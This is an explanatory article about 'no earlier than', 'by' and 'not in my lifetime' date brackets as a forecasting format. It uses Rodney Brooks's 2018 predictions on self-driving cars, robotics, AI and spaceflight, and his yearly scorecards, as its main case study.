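# Date-bracketed predictions: "no earlier than", "by" and "not in my lifetime" as forecasting formats

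## The 2018 list that made the format known

A date bracket is a prediction that limits when an event will happen without giving a probability. It can set an earliest date (commercial fusion power will come no earlier than 2040), a latest date (it will come by 2060) or both. People set such limits in ordinary talk all the time, most of all with the phrase "not in my lifetime". Forecasters who work with probabilities put a number on the same kind of claim, such as a 30% chance by 2040, and an audience can later compare their numbers with what happened. A date bracket omits the number but gives readers a plain sentence they can check against the calendar.

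The best-known collection of date brackets is a list about cars, robots, artificial intelligence and spaceflight that the Australian-born roboticist Rodney Brooks put on his blog on 1 January 2018. According to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he studied pure mathematics at Flinders University, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. He ran MIT's AI Lab from 1997 to 2003 and then its successor, CSAIL, until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also has a commercial stake in part of the field. The Los Angeles Times article *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) identifies him as a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and of Robust.AI, which makes robots for warehouses and factories.

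### The hype that Brooks was answering

In 2017 car makers and technology companies were promising self-driving cars within a few years. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty such forecasts by major executives, based on a snapshot from March of that year. By his count in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), eighteen had fallen due by the start of 2026, and none had come true. Such promises led some people to fear that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs and others to hope for a safe haven on Mars. Brooks (2020) explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he had meant his dates to slow such expectations down.

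Brooks also complained in the 2018 post that pundits, from physicists to entrepreneurs to academics, could make wild predictions about AI because they bore no responsibility for being right or wrong, and he included himself among them. He wrote "I am going to take responsibility for what I say", and to do so he attached explicit dates to his predictions, left the post where everyone could find it and let people hold him to it. He later described his yearly reviews of the predictions as a way of certifying his own seriousness.

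Brooks chose his dates using a rough rule. If the physics allows a technology but nobody has shown it working in a laboratory, he puts it a long, long way off. If it exists only as prototypes, it is still a long way off. If versions of it already run at scale and the remaining work is mostly evolutionary, it may arrive before too long, provided that people want it. He tested the rule on IPv6, an addressing standard that engineers defined in 1996 because the internet was running out of addresses. Under the rule, he would have expected universal adoption by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried from under 2% to just over 20% of traffic, depending on the category. Although Brooks was a sceptic, his rule was far too optimistic in this case, which was some reason to suspect that his new dates might be too early as well.

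### Three labels and an end date

Every date in the list was supposed to carry one of three labels, which Brooks defined as follows:

- NIML, "Not In My Lifetime", means not until after 1 January 2050.
- NET, "No Earlier Than", sets a lower limit. Under NET 2030 the event will not happen before 2030.
- BY sets an upper limit. Under BY 2030 the event will have happened by that year.

Sometimes he gave a NET and a BY for the same event, which makes a window.

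Brooks chose 2050 more for personal reasons than technological ones. He would be 95 by then and suspected he would be too exhausted to keep arguing about who had been right. He added that the date was 32 years away, a power of two, and that it closes the first half of the century. His wording of NIML ("not in my lifetime") has changed slightly since. It was "beyond December 31st, 2049" in 2020 and "not before 2050" by 2026. The versions differ only on whether January 1, 2050 counts as NIML.

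NET was an established term in rocketry long before Brooks used it. Kennedy Space Center Visitor Complex's *A Guide to Acronyms Used at Kennedy Space Center* (2024) defines it as the earliest scheduled time at which a rocket could lift off, and warns that the launch may be later. The phrase also appears in the legend of a NASA launch schedule that Defense Daily's *NASA's Shuttle and Rocket Missions* (2008) reproduced ten years before the list. Brooks has followed spaceflight since childhood and devoted one of his three tables to it, so he may well have picked the term up there, but he does not name a source. He uses it differently from launch planners, who can keep a rocket on the ground until the NET date, because he has no such control over the events he predicts. He gave NET 2036 for the first flying car on general sale in the United States, and noted "a real possibility" that it would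 not happen by 2050 at all.

### How a row comes to a verdict

In the space table, for example, Brooks predicted that a private company would next launch people, meaning test pilots or engineers, on a suborbital flight BY 2018. Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December 2018. That day is the arrival date, the date on which the predicted event happens, if it ever does. On 1 January 2019 Brooks compared the flight with the wording of the row, entered it in his table and counted the prediction as correct. This decision is the resolution. The wording of the row was the resolution criterion, the written test for whether a prediction came true.

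This row was easy to judge because Virgin Galactic is a private company, the flight carried people, and more than two weeks of the year remained. Even so, Brooks had not specified how high a suborbital flight has to go. He admitted in 2018 that being precise about what he was predicting was "almost impossible", and the fiercest arguments over the list have been more about wording than dates, especially whether a taxi that can call on remote human helpers counts as "driverless".

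A "no earlier than" prediction can also resolve without the event ever happening. Brooks wrote that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, marked the prediction as correct in July 2026, half a year before its date, because he saw no way for the share to more than triple in the remaining months.

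### What the list contains

The three tables of the 2018 post have 43 rows and 53 dates. The numbers differ because some rows hold a window and others split one technology into stages. A robot that can find its way around almost any American home, for example, has NET 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, NET 2030 for an expensive product and NET 2035 for an affordable one. A count of the labels gives this picture:

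| Table | Rows | NET | BY | NIML | No label | All dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving, electric and flying cars | 18 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Robotics, AI and machine learning | 14 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Space travel | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 43 | 36 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 53 |

The date without a label is "2025", for the deployment of a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context. Five rows are windows, which leaves 31 NETs that stand alone. Since NIML is also a lower limit, 42 of the 53 dates, or about four in five, are claims that something will not happen before a certain time. Only four BYs stand alone, and one is hardly a forecast because Brooks published it in 2018 with the date BY 2017. It was for "academic rumblings" about the limits of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), which he commented were already under way.

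This imbalance follows from the purpose of the list, since Brooks wrote many of the NETs in response to somebody else's BY. SpaceX had said that it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks wrote NET 2026. The latest date for a trip by two paying customers around the Moon was the end of 2018, and he wrote NET 2020. He told a reader that he included flying cars because companies such as Uber were promising them for about 2020, which he thought was "total overreach". Brooks picked his questions largely from claims he already believed to be inflated, so a good record on them is better evidence about those claims than about how he would do on questions somebody else had chosen.

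Brooks also left questions out. The day before he published, Bitcoin opened at $12,897.70, a price that seemed insane to him, and he almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He dropped the idea because he had no expertise in cryptocurrency pricing. He tells this story at his own expense. Because he chose which questions to answer, the bad prediction he left out cannot count against him.

### From yearly scorecards to the clear-out of July 2026

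Brooks published his first "annual self appraisal", *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (2019), exactly a year after the list. He left the original post unchanged, including its typing errors, and copied its tables into each new scorecard with an extra column for dated comments. Five predictions had resolved by January 2019, all in his favour, and the number was still five a year later, when he called the second scorecard "a boring update". *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), the fifth, repeated his promise to continue for the full 32 years and said he was over a seventh of the way there. The Los Angeles Times covered the sixth in a column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), and two years later covered the eighth and explained his three labels to its readers.

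A record like this is useful only if the predictions stay fixed, and the scorecards mostly keep them so. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that he had never changed the predictions' text or dates, but one date did change. The first driverless taxi service with marked pick-up points is listed as NET 2022 in the 2018 post and the 2020 scorecard, but as NET 2021 in both versions from 2026. This looks like a copying error, and it doesn't affect the verdict, because Brooks holds that no truly driverless service of this kind existed even in 2023. When he has openly changed his mind, he has left the tables alone. The Los Angeles Times reports that he now expects people on Mars no earlier than 2040 and a settlement no earlier than 2050, but the old entries of 2032 and 2036 remain in place for grading.

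In January 2026 he said that the predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. He also announced that he would drop the long tables. He was a quarter of the way through the 32 years, and the dates were becoming less frequent.

He did this in July 2026. In a last pass he resolved seven more predictions early, all with dates from 2026 to 2028, which left 19 of the 53 dates open. Twelve of them are NETs, two are BYs and five are NIMLs; the nearest fall in 2030. Brooks said he dropped the tables because the remaining dates were becoming sparse and because many technologies had gone in directions that nobody expected in 2018. His example is flying cars, a term that used to mean vehicles that both drive on roads and fly, but now means electric helicopters without wheels. He will still review his three fields every January and mention each old prediction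 when its date comes up.

Brooks will give more of his attention to five new predictions, which he first posted on social media in March 2025. They concern quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, neural computation and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He calls them "directional" and says explicitly that they are about whether certain things will happen from 2026 through 2035, not when. This is a considerable change for a forecaster who made his name with dates. In 2030, it will be harder to tell whether one of the five is on course than to check an old entry marked NET 2030.

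Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published on 1 August 2026, sets out the reasoning behind many of his old "no earlier than" dates. He argues that people go wrong because they jump between processes that run at very different speeds. In his account, a research idea needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can develop within months. Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread at scale, hardware takes longer, and a technology needs over fifty years of deployment at scale to reshape the economy. Nobody can grade these durations as predictions without an agreed start date. One reader objected that the cycles might be getting shorter, perhaps ten years instead of twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. That is a fair appeal to history,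 but he gave no date by which he would concede the point.

Brooks's newest piece, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (8 November 2026), compares machine learning with steam power, which transformed one industry after another from 1712 until about 1900 and then stopped being the best answer to new problems. He writes that current machine learning techniques may reach a similar limit, but about when, he says only "We do not know." He does give a time frame for practical fusion power, which he says looks more and more likely within ten to twenty years. In 2018 he had also dated two related events in AI: popular press stories that the era of deep learning was over (BY 2020), and a generally agreed "next big thing" after it (NET 2023, BY 2027). Both predictions concerned what people would write or agree on, and his tables never included the technical limits of the methods themselves.

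## "No earlier than": what a lower limit claims and how it can fail

A NET is the claim that T ≥ t, where T is the arrival date and t is the first day of the year the forecaster names. For Brooks's row on electric cars, t is 1 January 2027, so he is right if they first reach 30% of US car sales in 2027, in 2090 or never. An event that never happens has no arrival date, and the simplest convention is to set T to infinity, which is later than any t. This is why Brooks could give flying cars NET 2036 while doubting that they would come by 2050.

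Only one thing can refute a NET: the event happening before t. Until t comes round the forecaster can still be wrong, and each year without the event removes one of the ways. Once t has passed, the prediction is true for good, whatever happens later. (The row of Brooks's list that is most often said to have failed in this way, on robotaxis, turns on what "driverless" means.)

A lower limit implies every earlier one. If no robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, as Brooks predicts, then none does before 2030 either. But lower limits on two different events don't show which comes first. In 2018 a reader objected that Brooks had placed dexterous robot hands (NET 2030) ahead of the dog-like robot, although dog-level intelligence evolved many millions of years before dexterous manipulation. Brooks answered that he had used NETs for both and so "in some sense did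 not specify an actual order". That is true of the NETs alone, since the dog could arrive in 2050 and the hands in 2060. But he had forgotten that his row on hands also has a BY date, 2040, with the comment "I hope!". If the hands arrive by 2040 and the dog no earlier than 2048, the hands come first.

### A date makes a denial decidable

Many sceptics leave out the date and say that something will never happen. The philosopher Karl Popper drew a distinction in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that explains the problem with this. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement. A single white raven refutes it, but no number of black ones can prove it, because there may always be another raven somewhere. "There is a white raven" is an existential statement, which one white raven proves and no search, however long, can refute.

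The prediction that robots will never look after the elderly is universal because it covers every day from now on. One capable robot would refute it, but it can never be confirmed. The opposite is true of the prediction that robots will do it some day, which can be confirmed but never refuted. Brooks predicts that no robot will give old people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. His prediction covers only ten years, so anyone can check it, and it will be settled by 1 January 2028.

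This works only if people hear about the event. Enrico Fermi oversaw the first critical nuclear chain reaction in 1942, but most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) recalls in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. A sceptic who had given the chain reaction NET 1943 would have thought he was right on New Year's Day 1943 and kept thinking so for more than two and a half years. Most of Brooks's technology rows are about things that people can buy or ride in, which are hard to hide. An early success is more likely to go unnoticed for his three laboratory demonstrations, because a company could keep a working robot secret.

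### Near dates are safe and far dates are bold

A NET is right with probability P(T ≥ t), which cannot increase as t gets later. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die once a year and the event happens the first time it shows a 1. The chance of getting no 1 in n rolls is 0.95ⁿ, so a limit one year ahead is right 95% of the time, a limit ten years ahead about 60%, and a limit 32 years ahead, the span of Brooks's list, about 19%. A forecaster who always named next year would usually be right but would give readers no useful information.

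*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, by the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2022), describes how communicators must choose between a narrow range, which risks being wrong, and a wide one, which risks complaints of vagueness. A blog post that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote uses the same trade-off to explain why people look so overconfident when asked for ranges, because the request encourages them to be precise. A "no earlier than" (NET) date is a range with one open end, and a forecaster widens it by choosing an earlier date. A scoring formula can penalise overly cautious dates, but a simple count of right and wrong predictions cannot.

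A NET has no probability attached, so readers also can't tell how sure the forecaster is. Asking for a probability may help less than expected. In a study that Teigen reviews, software developers estimated how long tasks would take, and their ranges were equally wide whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence.

The number of years is only a rough guide to boldness, because boldness also depends on what other people expect. Brooks's NET 2020 for the tourist trip around the Moon was just two years away, but it contradicted the announced date. One reader of the 2018 post bet that electric cars would have half of the US new-car market by 2030. On that path they would have passed 30% around the date Brooks had named, so anyone much more hopeful than this reader would have disagreed with his limit. Brooks remembers some people taking "great offense" at his pessimism. By July 2026 the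 electric-car limit was close to a certainty. It is therefore fairest to judge a limit's boldness as of the day the forecaster publishes it.

### The slide from limit to estimate

Electric cars never came near 30%. Their share reached a record of only 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers hurried to use government subsidies before they ended, and then fell again. Brooks calls NET 2027 "a solid prediction" and, in the next sentence, "probably wildly optimistic". The second comment is strange if 2027 is only a lower limit, because he left the arrival date open and so it cannot be later than he predicted. In retrospect, he seems to be treating 2027 as the year he thought electric cars might actually reach 30%.

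He does this repeatedly. About cities that ban human drivers, he wrote, "I was overly optimistic and so my prediction of NET 2027 is safe". In 2018 he thought a robot that carries parcels from a van into a house was at least ten years away, and he now expects it to take a lot longer. He was "way too optimistic" about funding for research into robots that care for the elderly, and he marked that prediction as correct too. He now thinks he got sucked into the hype about people on Mars and that his two dates were wildly optimistic, but because he framed both as NETs, he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036.

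His grading scheme has the same ambiguity. He colours each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. A NET is too pessimistic if the event happens before that date, but no outcome can make it too optimistic. Yet he judged a list made up mostly of lower limits "a little too optimistic" overall.

The obvious complaint is that the format lets a forecaster take credit for a miss. Suppose that in 2018 two people name 2032 for the first humans on Mars, one as an estimate and the other as a NET, and the landing comes in 2050. The estimate was 18 years off, but the NET was right, as it would have been if the landing had come in 2032. This holds even if both people privately expected 2032.

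In Brooks's defence, he was claiming only that a landing would not happen before 2032, and his 2018 comments support this reading. Beside NET 2036 for a permanent colony, he wrote that it would be "magical for the human race" if this happened by then. In the same table he called his own 2026 date for landing cargo optimistic, eight years before he had any reason to make excuses. Someone who writes this is naming the earliest date he can take seriously, which may be well before the date he expects.

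This is enough to defend the verdict of "correct". Each correct NET shows only that an event did not come before the date Brooks gave. It doesn't show that he knows how long things take, though a long column of correct predictions may suggest it. To judge that, readers would also need his best estimate of when the event would come, and most rows don't have one. Without it, they have to rely on his later admissions, which are candid but voluntary.

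These admissions can also be read more mildly. By "wildly optimistic" Brooks may mean only that he could have picked a much later date and still been right. If electric cars reach 30% in 2040, NET 2027 and NET 2039 are both right, but NET 2039 would have been far more informative in 2018. If that is what he means, he is admitting that he was timid, which is a fault in a forecaster even when the forecast is right.

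### How people hear "at least"

Like Brooks, at least three readers who commented on his 2018 post read a lower limit as an estimate. One called his date for the first Mars landing "a little optimistic". The reader who had asked about dogs and hands wanted to know what was so hard about the problem "that we are thirty years away". A father worked out from NET 2028 for delivery robots that his six-year-old daughter would be about 16 when robots could do all the work. Brooks replied about an online course the man had also mentioned, but did not correct the date.

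The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs, a rule known as the maxim of quantity. Teigen applies it to a climate scientist who predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees". The literal meaning allows any higher figure, but the rule leads listeners to expect one close to 1.5, such as 1.7, because a scientist who expected much more warming would have named a higher minimum. By the same reasoning, NET 2027 suggests 2027 or soon after, since someone who expected 2045 could have said NET 2040. Teigen's reading is an inference from Grice's rule, and he notes that researchers have rarely explored what one-sided estimates mean to people.

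A statement that sounds like an estimate can also be meant as a lower limit. In one line of studies, people learned that 100 batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in a test. They tended to say that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours, the minimum, and that it "can" last 3.5 hours, the maximum. So a person who says that a technology "will take ten years" may mean at least ten, and a listener who takes it as a best guess will expect the technology too soon.

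Even the choice between "at least" and "more than" has an effect. "At least" includes the number itself, as "no earlier than" includes the named year, while "more than" excludes it. For a fixed quantity known only roughly, such as the distance between two cities, ranges with inclusive limits are normally narrower and may seem more exact. Teigen and his colleagues found the reverse for air fares between the same two cities, which vary. An arrival date is a single fact, like the distance, but it also depends on events that have not happened yet, so it is hard to say which result applies.

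One-sided limits also steer attention. If a product costs between $100 and $150, "at least $100" makes it sound expensive and "less than $150" makes it sound affordable. In one experiment, participants who read that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons why it would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down, although a 40% chance fits both. If the same holds for dates, NET 2030 would make people think of obstacles and BY 2040 would make them think of progress, even though 2035 fits both.

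Listeners also think two speakers agree more when both use the same kind of limit than when they use opposite limits, even if the opposite limits are compatible. A sceptic who gives a NET and an enthusiast who gives a BY may therefore sound further apart than they are. Similarly, experts who revise an estimate seem more consistent if they use "more than" both times. A forecaster who moved his prediction for people on Mars from NET 2032 to NET 2040 could seem to hold the same opinion more firmly, whereas the same change between two plain estimates would look like an eight-year correction.

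In a lecture, Teigen (2025) described an older experiment on who gets credit after the outcome is known. Forecaster A says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and forecaster B says it is "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought that B had the higher probability in mind. A second group was asked to imagine that the price did reach $20 and say who had been more right, and two thirds chose A. People gave credit to the forecaster whose words pointed towards the outcome, even though B had apparently thought it more likely. "No earlier than" points towards delay, so if an event is late, an audience may well credit the sceptic with being on the right track without asking how much of the delay he foresaw. This is an extrapolation, since none of these examples involves the arrival of a new technology, but it fits how Brooks's readers reacted.

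Brooks's heavy use of lower limits matches ordinary speech. Halberg and Teigen's counts in *Framing of imprecise quantities* (2009) show that "more than" is far more common than "less than" for money, distances and durations, except when the numbers are very small.

Teigen's review also contains the best defence of Brooks. Teigen stresses that it matters whether speakers choose a frame freely or are responding to what somebody else has said. When Brooks answers SpaceX's date for landing cargo on Mars with "no earlier than 2026", he is contradicting the company, and readers following the exchange have little reason to think he expects the landing in 2026. The 2018 table had a comments column that gave SpaceX's date beside his own. The shortened tables of July 2026 have no such column, so their readers see only the event and "NET 2026".

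### The least impressive impossible feat

Brooks started with events and looked for dates, whereas Yudkowsky fixed the date and asked for an event. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. Any answer would be a NET with a date two years away. A date that close is normally safe, but asking for the least impressive feat made the question hard.

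After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding, and was "quite confident" that no system would score 80% or 90% within two years. A recent system had scored between 50% and 60%.

Yudkowsky concluded that the confident talk of distant dates was not based on any real model of progress. He argued that people who know what will be impossible in ten years should have some easier two-year limits ready. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. According to Yudkowsky, not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two.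 A reader of his essay made a similar point with a 20-sided die. A player waiting to roll a 1 still expects to need another 20 rolls just before it comes up.

The silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. A long-range NET implies a two-year one, so any panellist who was sure that general AI was decades away could safely have answered "general AI". The hard part was identifying the *least* impressive feat. A doctor can be certain that nobody will reach the age of 150 in the next two years without being able to name the lowest age that nobody will reach. Yudkowsky's historical cases are also ones in which the pessimist was wrong, and he acknowledges that people who called powered flight decades away had once been right. His examples are more useful for showing how NETs fail. A forecaster estimates the time remaining from how hard the work is with today's tools and knowledge, but then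 somebody improves them.

The Winograd answer is the easier of the two to check. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. In its best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and the system has to work out what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Guessing gives 50%, and people score around 95%. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on 60 similar problems. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, another reached 89.0% on a related set in June, and by November the best score on the standard set was 90.1%.

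Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the panellist had one year left, so the two years ended around late 2018. The limit seems to have held, but only by some months. Yudkowsky also mentioned a paper with results of up to 70% that could have appeared within 44 days of the conference. This seems to conflict with *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which gives 57.1% in 2018 as the first better-than-chance result on the original 285 examples. Presumably the 70% came from a different set of problems, and the panellist, as Yudkowsky quotes him, had not specified a set. The dishwasher answer would be even harder to grade because it included no number of dishes or required success rate.

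The creators of the Winograd test believed a system would need common sense to pass it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them, Ernest Davis, that engineers would use clever brute-force methods to solve the puzzles without any understanding. Davis and his co-authors conceded in 2022 that Hofstadter had been right. They cite a critique that attributes much of the apparent progress to lax evaluation, clues left in the test sentences and knowledge leaking from the training data. A sceptic who rules out a test score because he thinks the task requires understanding can be proved wrong by a system that gets the score some other way. If the 89% had come in the middle of 2018 instead of June 2019, the panellist could not have defended his prediction by saying that the system understood nothing, because he had ruled out such scores "regardless of the techniques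 people use".

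## "By" a date, and windows with two ends

In a BY prediction, the forecaster claims that an event will happen no later than the last day of the named year. Brooks states in his scorecards that BY 2018 is correct if the event happens in 2018. BY 2018 is therefore the exact opposite of NET 2019, and for any event exactly one of them is right.

Each year that passes without the event helps a NET and hurts a BY, which has less time left to come true. A forecast of commercial fusion power BY 2060 becomes permanently right on the day fusion power arrives, which could be next year. It is wrong if fusion power arrives after 2060 or never, but nobody can mark it wrong before 1 January 2061 without calling it early. A BY also implies every later BY, just as a NET implies every earlier NET.

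In ordinary English, "by 2031" can also mean before 2031 begins. Brooks gave "BY 2031" for the first major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area. In July 2026 he wrote that his expectation that this would happen "by 2032" was in grave danger. The two dates agree if "by 2032" means before 2032 begins; otherwise he seems to have moved his deadline by a year. Writing "by 31 December 2031" would have avoided the ambiguity.

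### Why promoters set deadlines and sceptics deny them

Through 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times, car makers, software developers and ride-hailing firms were predicting self-driving cars "no later than 2022". Companies probably like this form because investors, customers and possible recruits have to decide now whether to commit, and a latest date gives them something to plan around, while "no earlier than 2030" would give them a reason to wait. A prediction may also benefit a company more directly by raising its share price. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, thinks this certainly helped the company's share price, though he offers no price data.

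Sceptics prefer NETs largely because denying that something will happen by 2022 means saying that it will happen no earlier than 2023, if at all.

The sceptic therefore wins and the promoter loses if nothing happens, and there are many mundane reasons for nothing to happen. Brooks had given NET 2021 for a freeway lane that only driverless cars could use and NET 2023 for a profitable garage where cars park themselves. He thought both were entirely feasible, but the industry was pursuing full self-driving and nobody was building either. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that such things wouldn't happen for a while. He does as the predictions were worded, but their success is little evidence of how well he understood the technology.

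Promoters have some advantages too. A BY prediction can come true on any day before the deadline, while a sceptic normally has to wait for his date. An executive has some control over whether his company delivers, and he may be able to meet a loosely worded deadline with a weaker product. He can also avoid giving a firm date. According to Brooks, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, gave none when it announced in 2025 that it was aiming for weekly tourist flights.

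### The executives' chart

Brooks's chart of twenty forecasts by executives about driverless cars best illustrates how BYs go wrong. By his reading, all eighteen forecasts due by the end of 2025 failed. He took the forecasts from a website that collected them. For each one, he shows the year it was made and the year the cars were supposed to arrive, and he marks those he has since seen companies retract.

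According to one entry, Audi would reach full autonomy by 2017. In 2014 the chairman of Daimler said that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. In 2019 his successor, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check", saying that making the cars safe had proved harder than the company expected and that the company was now questioning how much money they would earn.

In the January 2021 edition, Brooks counted 12 of 21 forecasts as expired, and a year later he counted 17 of 23. Each time he judged that none had come true, but that verdict depends on his strict view that a car with remote human helpers is not driverless. A more lenient judge might pass some of the later forecasts.

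Even on the strict view, the chart is weaker evidence against executives than eighteen misses out of eighteen suggests. The forecasts all concern one technology, and the people who made them probably shared the same mistaken belief about how hard it was, so the misses are closer to one large error than to eighteen separate ones. The forecasts also come from a website about the driverless future, where cautious executives were less likely to appear. Some were not really BYs, because "could be ready by 2025" states a possibility, and a chairman who says it can later deny having promised anything. The president of SpaceX used a similar hedge in November 2024, when she said she "would not be surprised" by 400 launches of its Starship rocket in four years.

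Companies sometimes meet their deadlines. Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so, and Brooks, a strict grader, credits it with a record of keeping its promises. Waymo was looking only a year ahead and already ran the same service in three other cities, while the executives on the chart were mostly promising something that nobody had yet built.

Brooks himself has done better with upper limits. Eight of the ten BYs in his list have resolved, six of them correctly. But four of the six correct ones are about what academics, journalists or the AI field would be saying, including the BY 2027 for the "next big thing". The other four resolved BYs are about crewed rockets, and he got two right and two wrong. Three of those four, including both misses, are the upper limits of windows.

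### Weekly flights to the edge of space

In 2018 Brooks predicted that suborbital tourist flights would reach a regular rate of more than one a week NET 2022 and BY 2026. The NET date was correct, since by his count there were only four such flights in 2021, and more than one a week would have meant over fifty that year.

The second half failed slowly. Brooks called 2026 "doubtful" in January 2024 and "impossible" a year later. Then Blue Origin more than doubled its flights, to seven in 2025, and announced a goal of weekly flights. This gave him some hope, though in January 2026 he thought 2028 more plausible. At the end of that month Blue Origin paused the programme for two years to concentrate on landing people on the Moon. Its only competitor, Virgin Galactic, had not flown since June 2024 and planned only test flights of its new vehicles for late 2026.

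In July 2026 Brooks conceded, "It turns out that I was too optimistic." The window stays open until 31 December, but his concession is unlikely to prove wrong. It contradicts the start of the same section of his post, where he says that unexpected events had guaranteed that his predictions were correct. That is true of NET 2022 and of another row on orbital tourism, but not of BY 2026.

Brooks also wrote that for a while he might have been "spot on in predicting 2026 as the year that it might happen". He had named 2026 as the latest year, so any year from 2022 to 2026 would have been just as correct. He therefore sometimes treats his upper limits as estimates, as he does his lower ones.

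### Two companies in one row

In another row, Brooks dated the next launch of people into orbit on a US booster as NET 2019, BY 2021, and "BY 2022 (2 different companies)". SpaceX and Boeing were developing capsules for NASA, and both were officially due to fly crews in 2018.

| Part of the row | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NET 2019 | Neither company launched a crew in 2018 | Right |
| BY 2021 | SpaceX launched two NASA astronauts on 30 May 2020 | Right |
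| BY 2022, two companies | Boeing first launched a crew in June 2024 | Wrong |

SpaceX was two years behind its schedule but, as Brooks noted, inside his window. Software faults kept Boeing's uncrewed capsule from reaching the International Space Station in December 2019, but in January 2021 Brooks still saw a strong chance of success by 2022. Valve problems stopped a second attempt that August, and in January 2022 he thought it unlikely.

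When Boeing finally flew in June 2024, Brooks recorded that this was "three years later than I predicted". That overstates his error, because three years is the gap from 2021, his limit for the first company. Boeing was the second company, and it missed his limit for that, the end of 2022, by about a year and a half. He also complained that the capsule came back without its crew, whom SpaceX later brought home. The row requires only a launch, so June 2024 stands as the arrival date, even though everyone had assumed that the companies would return their passengers.

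Allowing an extra year for the second company was sensible, though perhaps still too short. If each company independently had an 80% chance of flying by a certain date, the chance that at least one would make it would be 96%, but the chance that both would make it would be only 64%. A BY for whichever company comes first is much safer than a BY for a particular company, such as an executive's promise about his own cars.

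### What a window is worth

These two rows contain five dates, of which three were right. Brooks scores 60% if we count dates, zero out of two if we count rows and require every date in a row to be right, and two out of two if one correct date per row is enough. Anyone who reports a hit rate therefore has to say what the unit is.

Scoring each date separately especially favors windows. An event that comes too early breaks the NET but satisfies the BY, and one that comes too late does the reverse. An ordinary window of one NET and one BY therefore always earns at least one hit, even if the forecaster knew nothing. If the forecaster claims the event will happen between two dates, it seems fairer to score the window as one prediction and mark it wrong when either end fails.

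Because the two ends cannot both fail, the chance that the whole window is right has a simple formula:

P(window) = P(NET) + P(BY) − 1

If each limit of a window is 90% likely to hold, the window as a whole is 80% likely to hold. At 70% for each limit, that falls to 40%, so a forecaster can be fairly confident in each limit and still be more likely wrong than right about the window.

If the 20-sided die is rolled once a year from 2018, the chance of no 1 before 2022 is about 81%, and the chance of a 1 by the end of 2026 is about 37%. The first 1 therefore falls in the window from 2022 to 2026 about 18% of the time. Extending the window to 2035 raises this to about 42%, but tells readers much less. For any event with the same chance of happening every year from 2018, the chance that it first happens between 2022 and 2026 is at most about 29%, whatever the yearly chance is. A forecaster who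 is confident in such a narrow window must think he knows something about the timing, for example that a vehicle is nearly ready or that a contract has a deadline.

Brooks had knowledge of this kind about crewed launches, where two companies had capsules well advanced, and he gave the first launch a window of three calendar years. Three other windows, including the one for weekly flights, cover five years each. The widest window, for dexterous robot hands, covers eleven, and even there he added "I hope!" to the upper limit. His list has few windows, partly because he can give one only if he believes the event will happen.

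### A date without a label

The one unlabelled date in Brooks's list belongs to the conversational agent, which also had to avoid falling easily into repeated patterns. He wrote NET 2023 for a laboratory demonstration but only "2025" for deployment. There are three ways to read this:

| Reading | Agent arrives in 2024 | In 2025 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET 2025 | Wrong | Right | Right |
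| BY 2025 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| In 2025 exactly | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

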